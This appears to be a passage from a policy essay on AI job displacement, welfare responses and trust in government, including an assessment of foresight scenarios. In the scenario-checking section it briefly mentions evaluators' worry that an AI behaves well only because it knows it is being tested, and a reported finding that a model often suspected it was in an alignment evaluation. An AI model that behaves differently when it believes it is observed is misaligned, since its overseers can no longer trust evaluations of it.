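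The source of the improvement is a concern for cohesion, though. In the mildest case, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. American pensions, for example, rise with prices after retirement, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. Dynan and colleagues suspect that the saving is partly illusory, because governments have usually let most kinds of spending keep up with GDP. If a future government did let spending fall behind, the budget would look healthy, but many pensioners would feel cheated.

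### What cuts do to trust

A government that runs short of money may cut spending, and there is good evidence that this is politically dangerous. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) found that unrest in European countries between 1919 and 2008 tended to follow spending cuts, while tax rises had only small effects.

Ponticelli and Voth found that the link between budget cuts and unrest remained after they adjusted for the state of the economy, which matters because recessions cause both cuts and anger. It also remained when they looked separately at cuts that governments had chosen to make. The link appeared only in democracies. People in dictatorships may be just as angry but have more to fear from protesting, so the finding is weak evidence about trust. For a government that has to pay for the effects of AI, raising taxes seems less likely to cause protests than cutting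 benefits, although twentieth-century taxpayers mostly had jobs.

From 2010 the British government cut many welfare payments, much more deeply in some places than others. According to Equally Ours' *University of Warwick working paper*, a summary of early results by the economist Thiemo Fetzer, one major welfare law cost £914 per working-age person in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and £177 in the City of London. In districts with an average loss, the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, gained 3.6 percentage points in the 2014 European elections and 11.6 points in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum.

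In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), the published version of the study, Fetzer also followed individuals over time and concluded that Remain could have won the referendum without austerity. People's answers about politics in general are better evidence about legitimacy than their votes. In *Had austerity not happened* (2018), Fetzer reported that people affected by the cuts became more likely to think that public officials didn't care about them and that their vote was unlikely to make a difference. These are standard survey measures of input legitimacy, and they got worse although nobody had lost the right to vote.

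The estimate for the referendum is less certain than the link itself. The cuts were deepest where many people already claimed benefits, and those places had been declining for decades and might have turned to UKIP anyway. Following the same people before and after a cut reduces this problem but can't remove it. Fetzer argues that the cuts activated grievances that had built up over a long time. On this view, the welfare state had limited the political effects of old economic losses. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit*, an article for a wider audience, Fetzer (2019) concludes that open trade and welfare support depend on each other. The same may be true of AI and welfare support.

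### What payments do to trust

Even if cutting support damages trust, adding support may not build it, because people may resent losing a benefit more than they appreciate gaining one. The best evidence on whether added support builds trust comes from two randomised trials of cash payments, and their results conflict.

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people chosen at random. They did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. In a survey near the end, recipients reported more trust in other people and in public institutions than unemployed people in the comparison group. Only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group responded, so the recipients who answered may have been unusually content. Because the payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, any real increase in trust probably came less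 from the money than from the end of conditions and paperwork, which would make it a gain in throughput legitimacy.

OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, ran the more generous American trial. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. The larger payments made little difference to whether people voted or to their political views. One possible explanation is that the money came from a private organisation, so recipients had no reason to think better of the government.

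Both trials paid a small number of people in a society where most adults worked, so recipients could feel lucky. If everyone received the same payment because there was too little work, nobody would feel lucky, and recipients might see the payment as compensation for work they would rather have kept.

### Four ways to replace lost income

The table gives a rough assessment of four policies that governments could use if AI displaced many workers.

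| Policy | How soon it helps | Cost | Likely complaint about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | As soon as someone takes a new, worse-paid job | Low to moderate | Two people in the same job end up with different incomes |
| Retraining | After months or years | Low to moderate | People do what the government asked and still find no work |
| Cash for everyone | Within weeks, once a payment system exists | Very high | The rich get it too, and so do people who don't want to work |
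| Public ownership of AI capital | After years, unless the state takes over existing shares | High at first, with possible returns later | Shareholders may call it confiscation, and politicians may misuse it |

Wage insurance makes up part of the difference between an old wage and a new one. Until 2022, US workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade could claim half the difference for up to two years. For someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year, that was $10,000 a year before the scheme's limits applied. Karger and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that a programme of this type shortened unemployment by about four months, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per person and paid for itself.

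This is an impressive record, but the money goes only to people who find another job. It would not help graduates who never found a first job, and so far the shortfall in white-collar jobs comes mainly from weak hiring. Officials would also find it very hard to tell whether someone lost their job because of AI or for another reason. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might have to cover a much wider group of laid-off workers, which would cost more.

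Retraining had the most support among economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues, with 72% in favour, and it was popular with the public too. Past American programmes have a mixed record. The best results came from programmes that selected applicants carefully, trained them for jobs that local employers were hiring for, and helped them with practical problems. Even successful training can lose its value. In one study, its effect on yearly earnings had faded by the end of a decade, possibly because technology had changed the labour market again. Training would lose its value sooner if AI could take on new jobs faster than people could learn them, and several economists in the survey doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid AI progress.

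Giving everyone cash avoids the need to decide who deserves help, but its main drawback is the cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. If the payment replaced existing benefits, money would move from poor households with children, elderly people or disabled members to people who need it less. Economists in the survey expected $1,000 a month to reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage points by 2030, though this would matter less if there weren't enough jobs anyway.

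Wages would be a shrinking source of funding for the cash payment. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek (2026) argues that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic.) One option is a tax on consumption, which owners of AI companies would pay when they spend their gains. But a consumption tax such as a sales tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, so voters might think it unfair unless the cash payment clearly outweighed it.

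Under public ownership, a national fund would hold shares in companies and use the returns for everyone's benefit, or each citizen would get shares in a personal account. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages over taxing profits. A narrow majority can cut a tax in one vote, but would find it harder to give away a publicly owned fund. Companies go to great lengths to avoid tax, but don't have the same reason to avoid paying their shareholders. People may also think of a dividend as their own money rather than a handout.

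A public investment fund earning 4% a year after inflation would need about $6.8 trillion to pay $1,000 a year to each of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. A government that borrowed to buy shares would be betting that their prices didn't already reflect AI's success. It would also have to choose between voting its shares, which would give politicians a new way to reward their friends, and leaving control of AI unchanged. Personal accounts would avoid some of these problems, but people could lose the money through bad investments.

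### Status and bargaining power

All four policies deal mainly with income, which is only part of what people lose when they lose their work. Dynan and colleagues describe an American survey of 12,000 people in which 67% thought a future where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need work for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal payment.

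Economists and the public disagree more about a job guarantee than about anything else in the survey by Karger and colleagues, with 14% of economists and 57% of the public supporting it. The economists expected it to bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies, so they must have had other objections, perhaps to its cost or to the usefulness of the jobs. A government that took their advice might choose an efficient policy and still disappoint most voters. Dynan and colleagues suggest care for older people as one kind of public work that could be useful, needs little equipment and might give the carers a sense of purpose.

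An experiment in a refugee camp gives some support to the public's view. Hussam and colleagues found that paid work improved people's well-being more than comparable support in cash, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. People in the camp had very little else to do, so the result may not hold for people with friends and other ways to spend their time.

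Evidence from Germany suggests that the value of work depends partly on what other people expect. Long-term unemployed people there become much more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement. They still have no job, but they now belong to a group that nobody expects to work. This fits Brand and Burgard's finding about people who lost a job close to retirement. If the shame of unemployment faded once most adults had no job, cash would replace more of what people had lost. But such norms could take a generation to change, and the first people to lose their work would live under the old ones.

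Bargaining power is harder to replace. People who live on a government payment have no labor to withhold, so they can't strike as workers can. Trammell and Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, share the concern behind the "intelligence curse" and argue that only spreading ownership of capital would be enough. Ownership may help, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could take over a fund they owned or cancel their shares, just as it could cut their payments.

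Pensioners keep their political influence without working, but Dynan and colleagues attribute the protection of their benefits partly to a belief that pensioners earned them by working and contributing throughout their lives. Young people who had never found a job would have no such record, and would need to persuade everyone else that they were entitled to a share for some other reason.

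## How far scenario evidence can be trusted

Scenario writers rarely claim to know what will happen. In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science argues that more data can't remove deep uncertainty about AI, and that scenarios help officials question their assumptions and find plans that would work in several futures. By that standard, a scenario about mass protests can be useful even if nobody ever protests. But this defence implies that people who work with scenarios think more broadly, or decide better, than people who don't, and researchers can test that.

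There is surprisingly little evidence on how far scenarios can be trusted. They became popular with companies after Shell, which used them, coped well with the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 reported using them. Shell's success proves little, since companies whose scenarios misled them had no reason to publicize it. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the research and found only three experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement, all conducted with students.

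### What experiments have found

Much of this research concerns overconfidence, because planners who are too sure of one future may not prepare for any other. In a 1993 study by Schoemaker, business students forecast things they knew about, such as a company's profit margin, and gave a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. The study had no control group, so reconsidering the questions without scenarios might have had the same effect.

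Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did have a control group, and they got the opposite result. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then made forecasts for the next fifty years on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one. The results may differ partly because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek had people rate their confidence. A person can feel surer of a forecast and still put a wide range around it.

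Showing people contrasting futures can backfire. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen its opposite. Foresight teams choose AI scenarios for their contrast, so a reader who sees "Slow Burn" next to "Take-Off" may find each more extreme than it would have seemed alone.

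The best evidence on how scenarios affect experts' judgement comes from Phadnis and colleagues' study of workshops at American transport agencies, where executives and officials judged real projects, such as highways and rail lines, with the next 30 years in mind. At a state transport department, the study compared 343 judgements made before the workshop with the same experts' judgements afterwards. Experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55% of cases, but overall confidence hardly moved. At a port, 69% of judgements changed, and average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

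The scenarios changed the experts' advice. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one scenario, and experts became more supportive of projects that did well in it and less supportive of those that did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of investing. This supports the use of scenarios, since keeping options open is sensible when the future is unclear. But the effect of a single scenario is a reason for caution. An official who studies only "Transformation Economy", the British scenario with recession-level unemployment and large protests, may favour income support because of which scenario they read.

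The workshops were part of real planning, so Phadnis and colleagues couldn't have a control group. A day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) made a more useful comparison in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend how to manage a fishery, and gave some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that worked across the whole range of conditions, which is what the British office hopes its readers will do.

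None of these experiments used scenarios about AI or measured anything like trust in government. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2022) raises the more basic problem that an experiment isolates one cause by controlling everything else, whereas people use scenarios because they can't control everything else. Derbyshire still considers experiments valuable, provided researchers distinguish between repeating a study exactly and testing the same idea in a new setting. The studies of confidence differ in participants, tasks and measures, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

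### Why a detailed story feels likely

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one mental bias to counter another. They use the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. A vivid scenario makes an unfamiliar future believable, which weakens a planner's attachment to the future they expected. But it may also lead the planner to overestimate how likely the scenario is.

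Suppose a story about AI and legitimacy has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that the story gets as far as a given step falls from 70% for the first to about 17% for the fifth.

1. AI replaces many office workers (70%).
2. Most of them can't find similar work (49%).
3. They blame the government (34%).
4. The government's response fails (24%).
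5. Trust in parliament falls and stays low (17%).

No step seems far-fetched, and each makes the next easier to imagine. The full story may therefore feel more plausible than the simple statement that trust in parliament will fall and stay low, although it can't be more likely. Even if every step had a 90% chance, the story would have only a 59% chance of happening as told.

The 17% is the probability that trust collapses by this route. Trust could also collapse after a corruption scandal or a lost war, so the figure doesn't justify relaxing, and preparations should cover more than the route described in the scenario.

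Experts, too, can overestimate how likely a future is after imagining it in detail. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists imagined how different futures for Canada and Japan could come about. The probabilities they assigned rose until those for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts a foresight team would most like to invite, those open to many points of view, apparently because they found every story somewhat plausible.

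### Checking scenarios against events

Some scenarios can be partly checked because they contain dated events. The Government Office for Science's 2023 set lists 15 "key turning points" for 2025 that would help bring about its five futures for 2030. The table compares some of these turning points with what happened.

| Future for 2030 | Expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips, and open-source developers learn to do more with less | Conflict didn't cut off supply, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable system trained at a fraction of the usual cost |
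| AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI companies turn from general systems to narrow ones | The leading companies kept building more general systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Competitively priced AI from authoritarian states reaches users worldwide | It did, starting with DeepSeek in January |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Capabilities rise quickly, and a medical breakthrough by AI wins the public over | Capabilities rose quickly, but the public remained wary |
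| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis | The largest technology companies more than doubled their investment between 2023 and 2025 |

The correct expectations are spread across several scenarios, as the office said they would be. But the scenarios also seem to have underestimated how fast AI would advance. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one of the two most technically advanced scenarios, AI in 2030 can work on a task for days or weeks, and evaluators worry that it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Some of the experts consulted thought such a future implausible by 2030.

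Parts of what some experts had thought too extreme for 2030 were real by 2026. According to the office's update, leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time by February 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

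The Centre for Future Generations gave more detailed dates in 2025. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026 because companies have run short of good data and investors have lost interest. Neither the stall nor the loss of investor interest has happened. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. However, the scenario was right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026.

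The Centre's "Take-off" scenario has been more accurate so far. It has AI agents doing in hours, from February 2026, what used to take teams of engineers days. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes something similar, with one engineer supervising Claude to convert about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days.

The "Big AI" scenario looks wrong about China. In it, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, but Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models. One of the main events in the "Arms race" scenario is a secret American project known to 200 people, so nobody outside government can check it.

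The failure of "Plateau" doesn't refute the whole set. The five scenarios describe incompatible courses for AI, so most of them were bound to miss, and the Centre never said that "Plateau" was likely. A set deserves criticism if events fall outside all of its scenarios, or if all the scenarios err in the same direction. One success isn't very impressive either. If each of the Centre's ten endings had an independent 30% chance of roughly matching events by luck, at least one would match 97% of the time.

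These checks also concern technology far more than society. None of the office's 15 turning points is about trust in government or trust between citizens. The Centre's social claims for 2025 and 2026, such as the claim that a growing minority of people form emotional bonds with AI companions, are mostly too vague to be proved wrong. A foresight team could therefore predict every model release correctly and still misjudge how citizens react.

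### Missing governments and missing citizens

The British scenarios leave out new government policy. That makes sense for a stress test, but it seriously limits their use for studying legitimacy, which depends heavily on what a government does. The office itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

In the office's own research, members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios thought that government and regulators were responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs. By that standard, a government that does nothing new while millions lose their jobs has failed. The protests in the scenarios are therefore better evidence about the effects of government inaction than about the effects of AI.

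Leaving out policy can also make a scenario too optimistic. A frightened government might put protesters under surveillance, or rush out an automated benefits system as flawed as Robodebt. Citizens would then lose trust because of what the state did, and a scenario without new policy omits that loss.

The public had a small part in the 2023 project. More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios and related work, while 32 members of the public, in three places, each attended two workshops. The public participants discussed summaries of the scenarios, so they could react to the experts' chosen futures but had little chance to propose others. The office acknowledges that the research was smaller and quicker than it should have been. The workshops were meant to explore people's reasons, not to produce percentages, and even a random sample of 32 people would have a margin of error of about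 17 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

The participants raised concerns that a foresight team might otherwise treat as minor. They expected older people to have the most trouble adapting, and they worried about losing skills and social connections. They also found risks easier to picture than benefits. The office thinks this was probably partly because it had designed the scenarios around risks, but participants had expressed more concern than excitement even before seeing the scenarios. Role-play exercises usually leave out ordinary citizens.

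### Society as an afterthought

Foresight teams tend to decide how the technology will develop before asking how people would respond. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" connects higher unemployment, unequal wages and poverty to weaker social cohesion in a single sentence. Studies of past job losses make that connection plausible, but they also found that it depends on whom people blame and what help they get.

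Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. The paper also observes that whom the public holds responsible for a layoff may matter more than whether AI caused it, which applies to the policy scenarios as well. If a company blames AI for job cuts it made because of falling sales, the anger at AI will be just as real. A scenario that derives the level of protest directly from the number of jobs AI replaces can't account for that anger.

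Jedlička's criticism applies less to the British scenarios, because they allow public opinion to affect technology. The office gives the example of genetically modified crops, which Britain has used less than some other parts of the world, partly because the public turned against them in the 1990s. Foresight teams could take this further by starting with a country that has lost trust in its government and asking what kind of AI its citizens would accept and its companies would dare to sell. Dujardin and colleagues came closest to this when they started from changes in European democracy.

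Several teams that describe the same social effects may also be repeating one another. The Centre for Future Generations thanks advisers including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes its own scenarios of rapid AI progress. It also thanks Jeff Alstott of RAND, which runs the "Day After" games, and Justin Bullock, who co-wrote the paper on free societies and the "narrow corridor". The Centre notes that their help doesn't imply endorsement. The advice probably improves each publication, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

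Sets of AI scenarios with correlated errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent sets. A standard formula gives an idea of how much less. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Nobody has measured this correlation for sets of AI scenarios, but if it were 0.6, four sets would provide as much evidence as 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4, independent ones.

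### Scenarios that change what happens

A published scenario, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it describes. Jedlička gives the example of Marx, who predicted conflict between workers and capitalists. Movements that set out to bring about this conflict drew on his prediction, and opponents organised in response. An account of mass unemployment and revolt could similarly help people who are angry about AI to see themselves as a group with a common enemy.

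Markets can react quickly to a scenario. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario written as if from 2028, after AI had caused high white-collar unemployment and a stock market crash. Citrini said it was not a prediction. Shares in several of the companies it named fell on the next trading day, and many commentators blamed the scenario. Investors were also reacting to news about American tariffs, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the scenario caused.

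Scenarios about trust may themselves affect trust. Granulo and colleagues found that people reported less trust in democracy after reading a short text about AI replacing workers than after reading one about AI creating jobs. Few voters read government foresight reports, but many see headlines about them. A ministry that publishes a scenario in which trust collapses might therefore contribute slightly to such a collapse, though a leak would probably do more damage if the ministry had kept the scenario secret.

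A scenario can also help prevent the events it describes. If a government reads about Transformation Economy, introduces generous wage insurance and avoids the protests, the scenario will look wrong in 2030 even though it had the effect its writers hoped for. Comparing the scenario with events can't distinguish this success from a bad guess unless somebody records which decisions the scenario changed.

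### Remedies and what they cost

Dated indicators would make the social parts of scenarios easier to check. For example, the Government Office for Science could state what share of displaced workers would have found new jobs by 2027 and 2028 in each of its scenarios. It could do the same for the share of people who think they have a say in what the government does. Somebody would have to collect the figures each year, and ministers might dislike publishing an estimate of how far trust could fall. Officials might also watch the indicators and miss a change nobody had thought to measure.

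Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that forecasters estimate the probability of events that would occur on the way to one scenario but not others. Suppose officials give a future like Transformation Economy a 20% chance. They think a sharp fall in graduate hiring by 2028 is 60% likely if that future is coming and 15% likely otherwise. If hiring does fall sharply, they should raise their estimate from 20% to 50%, because 0.2 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.15 are both 0.12, which makes that future as likely as not.

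Assigning probabilities to scenarios gives a government a reason to act before a crisis arrives. It would also expose the inflated probabilities that Tetlock found, since the figures for incompatible futures cannot add up to more than 100%. But good forecasts take time, and few of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed their long survey. Officials who see a low probability may also ignore a future that would be disastrous, which is one of the habits scenarios are meant to break.

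More members of the public could take part, and they could join when the team chooses its uncertainties rather than after it has written the scenarios. Organisers would need to pay people for their time and make an effort to reach those who distrust the government, who are the least likely to accept an invitation and the most relevant to the subject. This would take months, so the scenarios might describe society better but rely on an outdated account of AI. The office prepared its 2023 set quickly for a summit that November, but didn't publish it until April 2025, when several of the turning points were already due.

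Rival teams would help reduce repeated ideas. A team made up mainly of AI specialists and another of historians, sociologists and people who run local services could work separately from different reading lists. One team could be asked to explain how a country might lose a great many jobs without losing trust in its government. This would roughly double the cost and conflict with another of the British office's aims, which is for its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across government. If the teams disagreed, departments would have no shared baseline, although the disagreement might best reflect what is known.

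Britain could also test whether its scenarios improve decisions. Departments already use them, so the office could randomly choose which policy teams get the next set first. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used it could then test every team's plans against a shock that appears in none of the scenarios. Some teams would have to wait a few months for the new set, but they would serve as the control group that the transport workshops lacked.
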